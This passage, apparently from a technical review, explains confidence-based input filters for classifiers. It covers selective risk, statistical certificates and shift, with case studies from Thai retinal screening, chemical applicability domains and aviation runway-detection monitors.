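Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls for one group, as in the portrait test by Jones and colleagues described earlier. That group was usually blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

A filter can also widen the accuracy gap between groups while raising accuracy for every group. In MultiNLI, one of the study's text datasets, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the misleading cue. Lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

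Jones and colleagues prove that filtering by confidence raises a group's accuracy at every threshold if its accuracy without a filter is above 50%, and lowers it at every threshold if that accuracy is below 50%. The proof assumes that the group's signed margins, described earlier, follow a bell curve or any of a wider family of symmetric distributions.

A recent test on vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, fits this rule. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) gave three such models photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The models had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by choosing either among 200 species names or between the words "waterbird" and "landbird". The filter used the gap between the top two logits. The table shows error rates at about 90% and 70% coverage.

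| Model | Descriptions | All images, 90% → 70% | Worst group, 90% → 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | species names | 12.6% → 6.9% | 30.6% → 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | species names | 10.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 21.4% |
| SigLIP | species names | 2.8% → 0.7% | 6.7% → 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | two words | 27.9% → 24.6% | 57.2% → 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | two words | 37.2% → 34.7% | 73.0% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP | two words | 14.6% → 10.3% | 51.2% → 52.7% |

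The overall error rate falls in every row. The worst group's error rate falls in the three rows where it starts below 50% and rises in the three where it starts above 50%. The models are the same in both halves of the table, so changing only the written descriptions made the filter harm the worst group instead of helping it.

The share of images that get an answer can also differ between groups. With LAION CLIP and species names, a threshold at which the model answered for 82% of all images gave answers for only 60% of those in the least-covered group. Sahoo and colleagues trace much of this difference to the background. The gap between the logits tends to be large when a bird is in its usual setting, partly because the setting supports the answer.

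Filtering by the largest logit instead reduced the difference in coverage from 22 points to 4, but raised the overall error rate from 7.3% to 9.2%. It did not work on a second collection, which showed 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting, and raised the error rate in the worst setting there by 5 to 7 points. For OpenAI CLIP, adding random noise to the original score gave a better combination of even coverage and low error.

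A more reliable remedy may be to make the classifier equally accurate on all groups before adding a filter. Jones and colleagues retrained their classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst group, and filtering then raised accuracy for that group at close to the rate expected of a filter that treats all groups equally. But this requires group labels for the training data and a new classifier, so it isn't an option when the classifier has to stay fixed.

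## Setting the threshold without labels from the shifted data

The best threshold for a filter depends on how accuracy and coverage trade off on the shifted data. Measuring that tradeoff requires correct labels for those data. Researchers have these labels in tests, but an operator who has just installed a new camera does not, so, as Müller and colleagues point out, the operator can't measure the tradeoff when choosing a threshold.

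Unlabelled images do answer half of the question. To find the coverage at any threshold, the operator only has to count the images that pass. Accuracy is different. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 new images pass. The images and their scores could be the same whether the classifier is right about 590 of the 600 or only 400, and any rule that uses no labels would choose the same threshold in both cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument formally for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. Without an assumption that links the old data to the new, collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help. (PQ learning gets round this by assuming that the correct labels follow a rule of a known kind.)

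### Quantiles, costs and target accuracies

Operators usually set the threshold using only in-distribution data. They score some held-out images and choose the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This requires no labels, and with 1,000 held-out images, the share of in-distribution images that the filter rejects will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5%.

But the quantile sets only the share of familiar images that the filter accepts. Müller and colleagues applied this rule to nine scores on six collections, and median coverage on the new domains was below 95% in all 54 combinations, ranging from 19% to 94%. Coverage can be hard to predict even for one score and one kind of shift. With Mahalanobis distance on the car interiors, median coverage was 20%, but coverage ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the car model and the classifier. The rule also does not depend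 on the classifier's accuracy, so it rejects 5% of familiar images whether the classifier gets 99% or 60% of them right.

A second option is Chow's rule, which turns the cost of a rejection into a limit on the chance of error. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* that setting this cost is not straightforward and depends on the context. A clinic may know what it pays a doctor to look at a scan, but probably has no agreed price for a missed tumour. The rule also needs the chance of error at each score, which an operator without labels from the shifted data has to estimate from familiar data.

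Müller and colleagues tried a third option, which starts from a target accuracy. They trained a small network to predict, from the outlier score alone, how likely the classifier is to be wrong on familiar data. The predicted probability could only rise with the score, so the network ranked inputs in the same order as the score did. The filter then accepted an input if its predicted chance of error was no higher than the classifier's overall error rate on familiar data.

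This rule is stricter than a limit on the average error rate because it applies to each input. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of familiar images, the filter accepts only images with a predicted chance of error of 10% or less, and the average among them might be 3%. The error rate on accepted images could then triple before accuracy fell below its level on familiar images. With ViM, accuracy on the new domain reached that level in most cases, but coverage was low. The largest logit gave higher coverage, but accuracy often fell short, for example on the wildlife cameras. Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative because of such failures.

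### A certificate, step by step

An estimate from a small sample can also be wrong by chance. A filter that lets through two errors in 100 labelled images may have a true error rate of 6%. A statistical certificate accounts for this by using an upper bound on the true error rate instead of the observed rate. Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment is a simple example.

Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and then froze it. It labelled 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The experiment compared five scores: the largest softmax probability, the entropy, the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class, a combination of the first two, and a combination of all three. Separate sets of 1,000 images supplied the class averages, the weights for the combinations, and the calibration set. The certificate then takes four steps:

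1. Fix the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label. Each score gets 21, at evenly spaced quantiles. With five scores and three sizes of calibration set (250, 500 and 1,000 images), this makes 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules.
2. For each rule, count the calibration images it accepts and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the rule's true error rate from these two counts.
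4. Among the rules whose bound is no higher than the target, choose the one that accepts the most images. If there is none, report "not certified" and reject everything.

The bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the highest true error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still have a probability of at least δ′. For a single rule and 95% confidence, δ′ would be 0.05. But someone who picks the best of 315 rules is likely to pick one that was lucky, so Gogulapati applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed failure probability among all the rules:

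δ′ = 0.05 / 315 = 0.000159

The chance that any of the 315 bounds is too low is then at most 5%, so the choice in the fourth step is safe. (A rule must also accept at least 20 calibration images.)

The same numbers determine how many labelled images the certificate needs. If a rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no error among m accepted images would be 0.95ᵐ. To certify a 5% target, this chance must be no higher than δ′:

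0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.000159, so m ≥ ln(0.000159) / ln(0.95) = 170.6

The rule therefore has to accept at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or 220 with one error. A single rule fixed in advance would need only 59 error-free images, so testing 315 rules roughly triples the requirement. Tightening the target to 1% has a larger effect, raising the requirement from 171 to 871.

The table shows test coverage at the 5% target, with the error rate on accepted test images in brackets.

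| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.84% (0.65%) | 80.56% (1.30%) | 84.82% (2.05%) |
| All three signals | not certified | 67.67% (1.52%) | 80.61% (2.21%) |
| Distance alone | not certified | not certified | 61.96% (1.65%) |

Softmax alone and softmax combined with entropy gave almost the same results as entropy alone. Adding distance lowered coverage at every calibration set size because it put more errors among the most trusted images. The 5,000 test images ranked safest included 8 errors under entropy and 34 under the three-signal score. With 250 calibration images, a rule has to accept more than two thirds of them with no error, and a few errors ranked as safe make that very unlikely.

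Entropy's pass with 250 calibration images was lucky. It accepted 178 of them without an error, which gave a bound of 4.80% on its error rate. At its test error rate of 0.65%, 178 images would contain no error only about 31% of the time, so another draw of 250 would probably have left entropy uncertified too.

The certificate is also conservative when it succeeds. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy's actual error rate was 2.05%, well under half the target. Its error rate on the test images was still below the target at 90% coverage, at 3.12%, so the certified threshold made coverage at least five points lower than necessary.

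ShiftGuard tested only clean CIFAR-10 images, and Gogulapati says that its guarantee does not extend to shifted data. The experiment also used a single training run and a very simple distance, so it doesn't rule out better results from other outlier scores.

Certificates can be unreliable even on familiar data when the target is very strict. Pugnana and colleagues applied an older algorithm of this kind, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, to 16 methods at 99.9% confidence. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The best method's error rate averaged about a third of the target, but the worst method's was almost three times the target.

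Small calibration sets may be part of the reason. One of the data sets, BreastMNIST, left only 78 images for calibration. Its strictest target was an error rate of about 2.7%, and certifying that rate at 99.9% confidence requires at least 254 accepted images with no errors. A sound procedure would therefore have to return no threshold, and any threshold an algorithm did return would have no guarantee.

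### Two ways a shift can break the guarantee

A certificate assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. The invented example below divides inputs into three bands by outlier score. The filter accepts the low and middle bands, with a target selective risk of 5%. Each cell gives the band's share of all inputs and the classifier's error rate in that band.

| Score band | Familiar data | The scores move | The link changes |
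|---|---|---|---|
| Low, accepted | 80%, error 1% | 20%, error 1% | 80%, error 6% |
| Middle, accepted | 10%, error 10% | 40%, error 10% | 10%, error 15% |
| High, rejected | 10%, error 40% | 40%, error 40% | 10%, error 40% |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 7% | 7% |

In the second column, the error rate at each score is unchanged, but more inputs have middling scores. The operator can see this increase without labels and correct the risk estimate for it. Using the new shares and the old error rates, the risk is (0.2 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%) / 0.6 = 7%. Rejecting the middle band as well would reduce the risk to 1%, at 20% coverage.

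In the last column, the risk has more than tripled, but the increase can't be detected from the scores, which look exactly as they did before, or from the rejection rate.

The link between score and error can change even under pure covariate shift, because inputs with the same score can differ in other ways. Suppose that 95% of the low-scoring familiar images are daytime pictures with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are night pictures with an error rate of 10.5%. The average error rate is 1%. If the night pictures' share rises to 55%, the average rises to 6%, although the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of picture. This happened in Kamath and colleagues' question-answering test, where answers with the same softmax probability were right much less often on foreign questions.

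### Reweighting the old labels

If the shift is a covariate shift, the old labels can in principle still give the new risk. Let w(x) be how many times as common an input is in the new data as in the old. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that weighting the old losses in this way identifies a model's risk on the new data. For a filter, the weighted sums run over the accepted calibration images:

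selective risk on new data ≈ (sum of w(x) over the errors) / (sum of w(x) over all accepted images)

When the scores moved, the right weights were 0.25 for the low band and 4 for the middle one. When the link changed, weights based on the bands would all have been 1 and corrected nothing. Among the low-scoring pictures, night ones needed a weight of 11 and daytime ones about 0.47, so to set the weights the operator would have had to know that time of day mattered.

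*Certify or Refuse* examines how much an operator must know about the weights. Its certificate guarantees a minimum coverage as well as a maximum risk, since a filter can meet a risk target by rejecting nearly everything. The operator can check the coverage with unlabelled new inputs alone. But the paper proves that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough in general to certify the risk. A certificate becomes possible if the operator can divide the inputs in advance into groups within which the weight is constant.

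The certificate succeeds far less often when the weights must be estimated. In 1,024 artificial test settings, it succeeded in 583 with the exact weights and in only 8 with estimated ones. Neither version certified a filter that broke its limits. A simpler method that used estimated values without allowing for error had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. In a test on real data, with SQuAD as the familiar source and questions about news articles as the new one, the certificate approved no threshold. A later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met both limits.

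*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) adds a third quantity, the value of the answers minus the cost of the rejections. This brings the cost-based approach into a certificate, but the certificate assumes that the new data come from the same source as the calibration data.

### Target coverage and actual coverage

Pugnana and colleagues also measured how far coverage was from its target. They compared 18 methods, most of which use some form of confidence score, on 44 data sets of images and tables. They set each threshold at a quantile of the scores on a calibration set, for target coverages from 70% to 99%.

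This worked well on ordinary test data. Four methods never fell more than two percentage points short of the target on tasks with more than two classes. With no shortfall allowed, methods on two-class tasks met the target only 40% to 57% of the time, roughly what chance variation would produce.

They then fed the image classifiers images of random pixels, for which the ideal coverage is zero. No method rejected all of them on every data set. The best one, which measured the entropy of ten networks' predictions, accepted an average of 46% of the noise images at a target coverage of 99%, and 15% at a target of 70%.

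The results behind these averages varied greatly with the classifier's training data. For classifiers trained on house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all the noise at the lower targets. For those trained on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells, most methods accepted nearly all of it at every target. At a target of 70%, those filters accepted a larger share of the random noise than of the images they had been calibrated on.

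Real photographs from other collections were easier to reject. At a target coverage of 70%, the best method accepted 5.7% of CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. For clothing pictures given to a digit classifier, and for CIFAR-10 images given to a house-number classifier, 11 of the 16 methods accepted less than 1%. So with the same 70% target, actual coverage could be almost nothing or almost everything. These tests used only inputs that belonged to none of the classifier's classes, so they don't measure coverage on blurred or noisy images of familiar classes.

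Coverage can also change when the mix of classes changes, even if all the images are familiar. In seven two-class data sets where one class was rare, 11 of the 18 methods accepted the rare class much less often than the common one. At 70% coverage, fewer than about 35% of the rare-class inputs passed. If the rare class became more common, overall coverage would fall.

### Whether examples of expected threats help

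An operator who expects fog or a dirty lens could collect some examples, label them and include them when choosing the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on four filters (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box). They used much the same method as Guérin and colleagues, with nine threats for each classifier, ranging from new classes to adversarial attacks.

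For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold on four different sets of labelled images, then measured how well the filter separated right answers from wrong ones on a mix of familiar images and that threat.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Familiar images and the threat itself | best |
| Familiar images only | best option if the threat is unknown |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | no better overall than familiar images only |
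| Familiar images, the threat itself and the eight others | about the same as with only the eight others |

Tuning the filter on examples of the actual threat helped, but tuning it on examples of other threats did not, and adding those to the right examples cancelled their benefit. Dang and colleagues suggest that mixing threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the mixture suits none of the individual threats. In one case they examined, a Mahalanobis filter facing an adversarial attack, tuning on the mixture set the threshold too low under one objective and too high under another.

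The pool of other threats was very broad, and the researchers leave open whether more closely related examples would help. For example, blurred images might help in choosing a threshold for fog even if images of house numbers do not. The study also ranks the four approaches without reporting how large the differences are in practice. An operator with labelled examples of the expected threat could instead use them to retrain the classifier, if changing it is allowed.

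The choice of tuning objective mattered as well. The researchers first used the F1 score, which led the filter to reject every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. They got better results with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers kept)

Thresholds tuned this way had better g-means and F1 scores than thresholds set by the common rule of keeping 95% of correct answers, but they aren't better for every user. For example, a classifier might get 930 of 1,000 images right. A filter that rejects 80% of the errors and keeps 80% of the correct answers has a g-mean of 0.80, while one that rejects 40% of the errors and keeps 95% of the correct answers has a g-mean of 0.62. The first filter removes 28 more errors but loses about 140 more correct answers, or five for each extra error removed. Someone who considers a rejection half as bad as an error should prefer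 the second filter.

### What an operator can watch without labels

The rejection rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to reject 5% of 1,000 familiar images, then measures the rejection rate on each batch of 1,000 new inputs. If the inputs haven't changed, the rate will usually stay between about 3% and 7%. A rate of 15% almost certainly means the inputs have changed.

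A change in the rejection rate, or the lack of one, is not a reliable sign of how accurate the classifier is. On the car interiors, the nearest-neighbour filter rejected most images for only a small gain in accuracy, while nearly all the LabelMe photographs passed despite the classifier's poor accuracy on them.

A fall in the rejection rate deserves as much attention as a rise. If a broken camera sent random noise to one of the TissueMNIST classifiers with a 70% target, the rejection rate would drop from 30% to almost zero.

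The full distribution of scores is more informative than the rejection rate alone. In the three-band example, suppose the low band shrinks from 80% of inputs to 30% and the middle band grows from 10% to 60%. The filter still rejects 10%, but the selective risk rises from 2% to 7%. A weekly histogram of the scores would show this shift, but it would not show a change in the error rate at a given score.

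The operator can detect that kind of change only with labels, but checking one fixed threshold takes fewer labels than choosing among hundreds of thresholds. If an expert labels 59 randomly chosen accepted inputs and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the current selective risk is below 5%. If the expert decides in advance to allow one error, the same guarantee requires 93 labeled inputs.

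## Input filters in clinics, chemistry and aviation

Checking a sample of accepted inputs shows how often the classifier gets them wrong, but not what happens to the inputs that the filter rejects. In a working system, those inputs still need an answer, which may have to come from an eye specialist, a laboratory or a pilot. The consequences of a rejection depend largely on who supplies that answer.

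### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Google developed a deep-learning system that screens photographs of the back of the eye for it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied nurses who used the system in eleven clinics in Thailand. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses.

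The system rejected any photograph below a set level of quality. This filter measured image quality, but the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, so poor photographs were also unfamiliar to it. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the filter rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some of the photographs had blurs or dark areas that might hide the parts of the eye needed for a definite result (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

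Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses lost time retaking or editing the images. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, so every retake also held up the queue. One nurse told the researchers that slow internet had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours.

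The nurses were most frustrated when they thought a refused photograph showed a healthy eye. They may often have been right, since Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present, though not how severe it was. But this ability varied among nurses, so their impressions don't show how many of the refused eyes were healthy.

For some patients, the first version of the trial may have been worse than having no AI. Before the trial, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches to an eye specialist, who typically replied within one or two weeks. (MIT Technology Review gives a maximum of ten weeks.) This was slow, but patients with healthy eyes didn't have to travel. In the trial, a refused photograph led automatically to a referral, even if the patient's eyes were healthy.

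The researchers then changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed each refused photograph together with the patient's medical records and referred only those patients who needed it. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It required no change to the classifier, the filter or the threshold.

Part of the burden fell on specialists, of whom Thailand has few. The country has 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, 60% of whom it aims to screen every year. If a fifth of the 2.7 million people screened needed a specialist to review their photographs, each retinal specialist would have 2,700 extra cases a year. Sharing the work among all of Thailand's roughly 1,500 ophthalmologists would reduce this to 360 each.

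Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran a larger study of the system in the same national screening programme. Across 7,651 patients, they found that the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. They referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs the system could not grade. A high referral rate could therefore result from either a lot of disease or a lot of bad photographs.

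Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that between 8% and 39% of images were refused in that study. The range presumably reflects differences in lighting, cameras and staff between sites. This is another case of one threshold giving very different coverage in different places, here with the same disease and software. The project continued, and Google reports that the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

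### Sending a photograph back to the camera

When a filter rejects an image, the easiest fallback is usually to take another photograph before the patient leaves. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, describes software that warns technicians about a low-quality image and prompts them to take another until one passes. The researchers did not use this feature in the field because they wanted to keep the AI from influencing the human grader. Their analysis also excluded patients if the grader had judged both eyes ungradable, so the accuracy results don't cover the people a filter would affect most.

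*Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* reports on a filter used in practice at seven small hospitals and health centres in China. If the classifier's only finding for an image was "blurred", with a probability of at least 95%, the system automatically sent the image back to be retaken. This happened to 1,362 of 7,529 images (18%) but only 341 of 3,610 people (9%), so the share of images a filter rejects can overstate the share of people it affects.

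Retina specialists reviewed the system's decisions on the other 3,269 people. Of the 1,958 people the system had flagged for referral, 66 did not need it. Of the 1,311 it had cleared, 11 should have been referred, six of them for diabetic retinopathy. These 77 errors give a selective risk of 2.4% at 91% coverage.

These results cannot show how much of that accuracy came from the filter, because they don't include answers for the 341 people whose photographs the filter rejected. Accuracy without the filter would have been between 88.4%, if the classifier had been wrong about all of them, and 97.9%, if it had been right about all of them. Accuracy with the filter was 97.6%, so its effect was between a gain of 9.2 percentage points and a loss of 0.2.

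Measuring a filter's effect requires a correct label and a prediction for each rejected image. Schreyer's test on skin photographs, described earlier, had both, but its filter rejected more than 90% of the smartphone photographs. A clinic relying on smartphones would have needed another way to assess nearly all its patients.

Retaking a photograph does not help if the problem is in the eye itself. A cataract, for example, can blur every picture, so a patient with one may need a specialist. If the camera or its operator is at fault, better photography may help more than a different threshold. In an MDedge report on AI screening in the Temple University health system in the United States, the retina specialist Jennifer Lim calls ungradable images a "fixable" problem but says that photographers need continued monitoring as well as initial training. The Hospitalist, reporting on the same study,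 adds that robotic cameras might eliminate some operator errors.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a compound's properties, such as toxicity, from a numerical description of its structure. A model trained on one family of compounds may be unreliable for another, so chemists define an "applicability domain", the range of compounds for which they trust the model's predictions. A rule that discards predictions for compounds outside this domain is an input filter.

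Regulators adopted the idea long before most of the image research in this field. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists five things that member countries agreed should accompany any model offered for regulatory use that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure. The third is "a defined domain of applicability". The notes explain that every model can make reliable predictions only for certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms. They don't prescribe a formula or threshold, and recommend further work on how to define a domain.

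REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, applies the principle to individual substances. *Predictive models and their appropriate use within the applicability domain* (Benfenati, 2010) lists its conditions for using a model's prediction: the model must be scientifically valid, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance and assessing its risk, and the method must be adequately documented. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, suggests that a company with two predictions could justify relying on one alone if the other is unreliable and outside the domain.

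Almost two decades after the original principles, OECD (2023) added principles for judging individual predictions. One requires the substance to be within the model's domain, and another requires the prediction to be reliable. This matches the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers.

### Measuring distance between molecules

Many domains use the distance from a new compound to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, describe three versions. Let v₁ to v_k be the vectors from the new compound to its k nearest training compounds, with k usually a small number such as five:

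κ = ‖v_k‖

γ = (‖v₁‖ + … + ‖v_k‖) / k

δ = ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖ / k

The first is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and the second is the average distance to all k. The third is the length of the sum of the vectors from the compound to its k neighbours, so neighbours on opposite sides cancel out. This length is small for a compound surrounded by training data and large for one beyond the edge of the data.

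This cancellation can hide a gap in the training data. In the earlier example with training points at (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1), the point (0, 0) lies between two clusters. With k = 4, its average distance γ is 3.16, but δ is zero because the four vectors cancel exactly. A filter that used only δ would treat this point as perfectly familiar.

Chemists often describe a molecule by a list of the substructures it contains. They compare two molecules by their Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of substructures they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 12 substructures, another has 10 and they share 8, the similarity is 8/14 = 0.57 and the distance is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43.

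*Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* filters inputs with a "bounding box" instead of a distance measure. The model accepts a polymer only if all its features occurred somewhere in the training data and it has every feature that all the training polymers share. This is less restrictive than many alternatives, which helps when a small data set would otherwise lead the filter to reject almost everything. Rejections are also easy to explain, because a chemist can see which feature was new or missing.

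### Distance against information from the model

A model may misclassify a compound or an image because the input is unlike the training data or because it lies close to the boundary between two classes. Klingspohn and colleagues expect closeness to the boundary to predict error better, because classes usually overlap most there.

The main early evidence comes from *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems* (Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues, 2010). It compared measures of prediction reliability on 30 models that predict the result of the Ames test, a laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. The measures that systematically performed best used an ensemble, a group of models that all make a prediction for the same compound, and treated disagreement within the group as a sign of unreliability. Klingspohn and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing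 that measures using only the compound's description were less powerful than those using information from the classifier.

They also point out that the comparison used a single data set. Still, the result agrees with the image benchmarks, in which the classifier's own confidence usually predicted errors on familiar classes better than distance did. Because the same result appeared in two such different fields, it is less likely to be specific to photographs or neural networks.

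Some chemists now define the domain by class probability alone. In *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, a model estimates the probability that a compound interacts with proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. The researchers label any prediction between 0.4 and 0.6 "out-of-domain" and exclude it from further evaluation. The compound might be very similar to the training compounds, so the label means that the model is uncertain. The resulting accuracy is a selective accuracy, so readers need the coverage to interpret it.

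A fixed band like this also depends on how well the probabilities match observed frequencies. An overconfident model may give a probability of 0.7 to compounds that are active only half the time, and the filter will keep them all. In a conference abstract in *11th German Conference on Chemoinformatics (GCC 2015)* (2016), Mathea and Baumann recommend adjusting the probabilities first. They use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's raw score to the observed frequency of each class. With two classes, this normally leaves the ranking within each predicted class unchanged but can change which compounds fall inside the band.

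### When the laboratory can also be wrong

A compound outside the domain usually needs a laboratory test. The company that wants to sell or develop it typically pays for the test and waits for the result. If the company instead relies on a wrong prediction, workers and customers exposed to the chemical may be harmed.

The Ames test's accuracy between laboratories, which Sushko and colleagues put at about 90%, gives the filter an unusually clear target. They found that a model could predict 30% to 60% of compounds with similar accuracy, and estimated that this could halve the cost of testing. The remaining compounds would still go to the laboratory.

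Because the fallback makes mistakes too, Chow's rule needs a small change. Let an error cost 1, let a test cost k, and suppose that the laboratory is wrong 10% of the time. If r(x) is the model's chance of error on compound x, a test is the cheaper choice when:

r(x) > 0.10 + k

If a test costs 5% as much as an error, the company should accept any prediction that is at least 85% likely to be right. Even if tests were free, the model's answer would be better than a test whenever its chance of error was below 10%. The same reasoning applies to doctors who read refused photographs, since they can also misread a blurred image.

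### Three monitors for a landing camera

In aviation, engineers usually call such a filter a runtime monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Software can then work out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears.

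The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is in a situation the engineers designed the system for. It uses other sensors, not the image, to check that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, is descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and meets similar limits on its direction and tilt.

The out-of-distribution monitor doesn't use the network. It measures the picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are), and rejects the picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.

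The out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that this network will fail. It applies the Outside-the-Box approach to the network's internal features for each detected runway, with boxes based only on correct detections in training. The term "out of model scope" comes from Guérin and colleagues, who ran the perfect-detector test described earlier. By this definition, many detectors called "out-of-distribution" are model-scope monitors. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, for example, normally use the network's own features.

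Dario and colleagues trained the network on computer-generated views of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 views of 79 others. An answer counted as correct only if the network's box closely matched the true runway and the network made no false detections. They report each monitor's effects as shares of all images. The following table gives the coverage and selective accuracy calculated from those shares.

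| Monitor | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Share of errors removed | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 79.5% | 80.4% | 23% | 20% |
| Out of distribution | 80.9% | 80.1% | 20% | 19% |
| Out of model scope | 89.4% | 81.9% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 59.2% | 82.3% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues emphasise that they remove about half the errors and that each catches errors the others miss, but the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would remove 41% of the errors. The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors are barely better than random rejection, while the model-scope monitor rejects errors at more than twice the rate it rejects correct answers.

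The operating-domain monitor is meant to keep the network out of situations its designers never intended it to handle, and these figures don't measure that benefit. The monitor may also reject a smaller share of pictures in use than it did in the test. About a fifth of the test pictures came from positions outside the permitted range, and an aircraft on a normal approach would probably be outside it less often.

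### Fog, blur and noise

In a second test, the researchers altered the pictures in five ways at three levels of severity. The operating-domain monitor can't detect these changes because the aircraft's position stays the same. The next table shows the other two monitors' results under some of these conditions.

| Altered pictures | Accuracy without a monitor | Out of distribution: coverage | Accuracy | Out of model scope: coverage | Accuracy |
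|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small change | 71.9% | 19.0% | 77.4% | 84.9% | 74.7% |
| Fog, medium | 73.9% | 21.4% | 71.0% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| Frosted blur, large | 59.3% | 28.3% | 56.2% | 81.3% | 60.1% |
| Noise, small | 68.1% | 0.2% | – | 84.7% | 66.9% |
| Noise, large | 18.4% | 0% | – | 86.8% | 11.4% |

The out-of-distribution monitor removed most of the errors on these pictures, which Dario and colleagues count as a success, but it did so mainly by rejecting most of the pictures. In medium fog, it discarded about four fifths of them, and the network was slightly less accurate on those the monitor kept. The benefit therefore comes from recognising a bad condition as a whole (the between-source part of the gain). The monitor did little to find the pictures within that condition that the network could still handle correctly.

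With heavy noise, the out-of-distribution monitor is clearly better. The network was wrong on more than 80% of the pictures, and this monitor rejected all of them. The model-scope monitor accepted 87% and left the network less accurate than before, because it rejected correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The noise had apparently disturbed the features that the monitor relied on. With a small amount of noise, the network still read 68% of the pictures correctly, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly all of those answers.

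Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions. This is reasonable for the altered pictures, but the same monitor also rejected 19% of the ordinary ones, and an aircraft would face that rejection rate on every flight. They conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### What the European regulator asks for

Guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a component's operating domain as the conditions in which it should work as intended, such as particular places, weather or times of day. The guidance recommends that training data represent this domain, but when Dario and colleagues checked their public training set against their own definition of the domain, only 64% of its 12,212 images fell within it.

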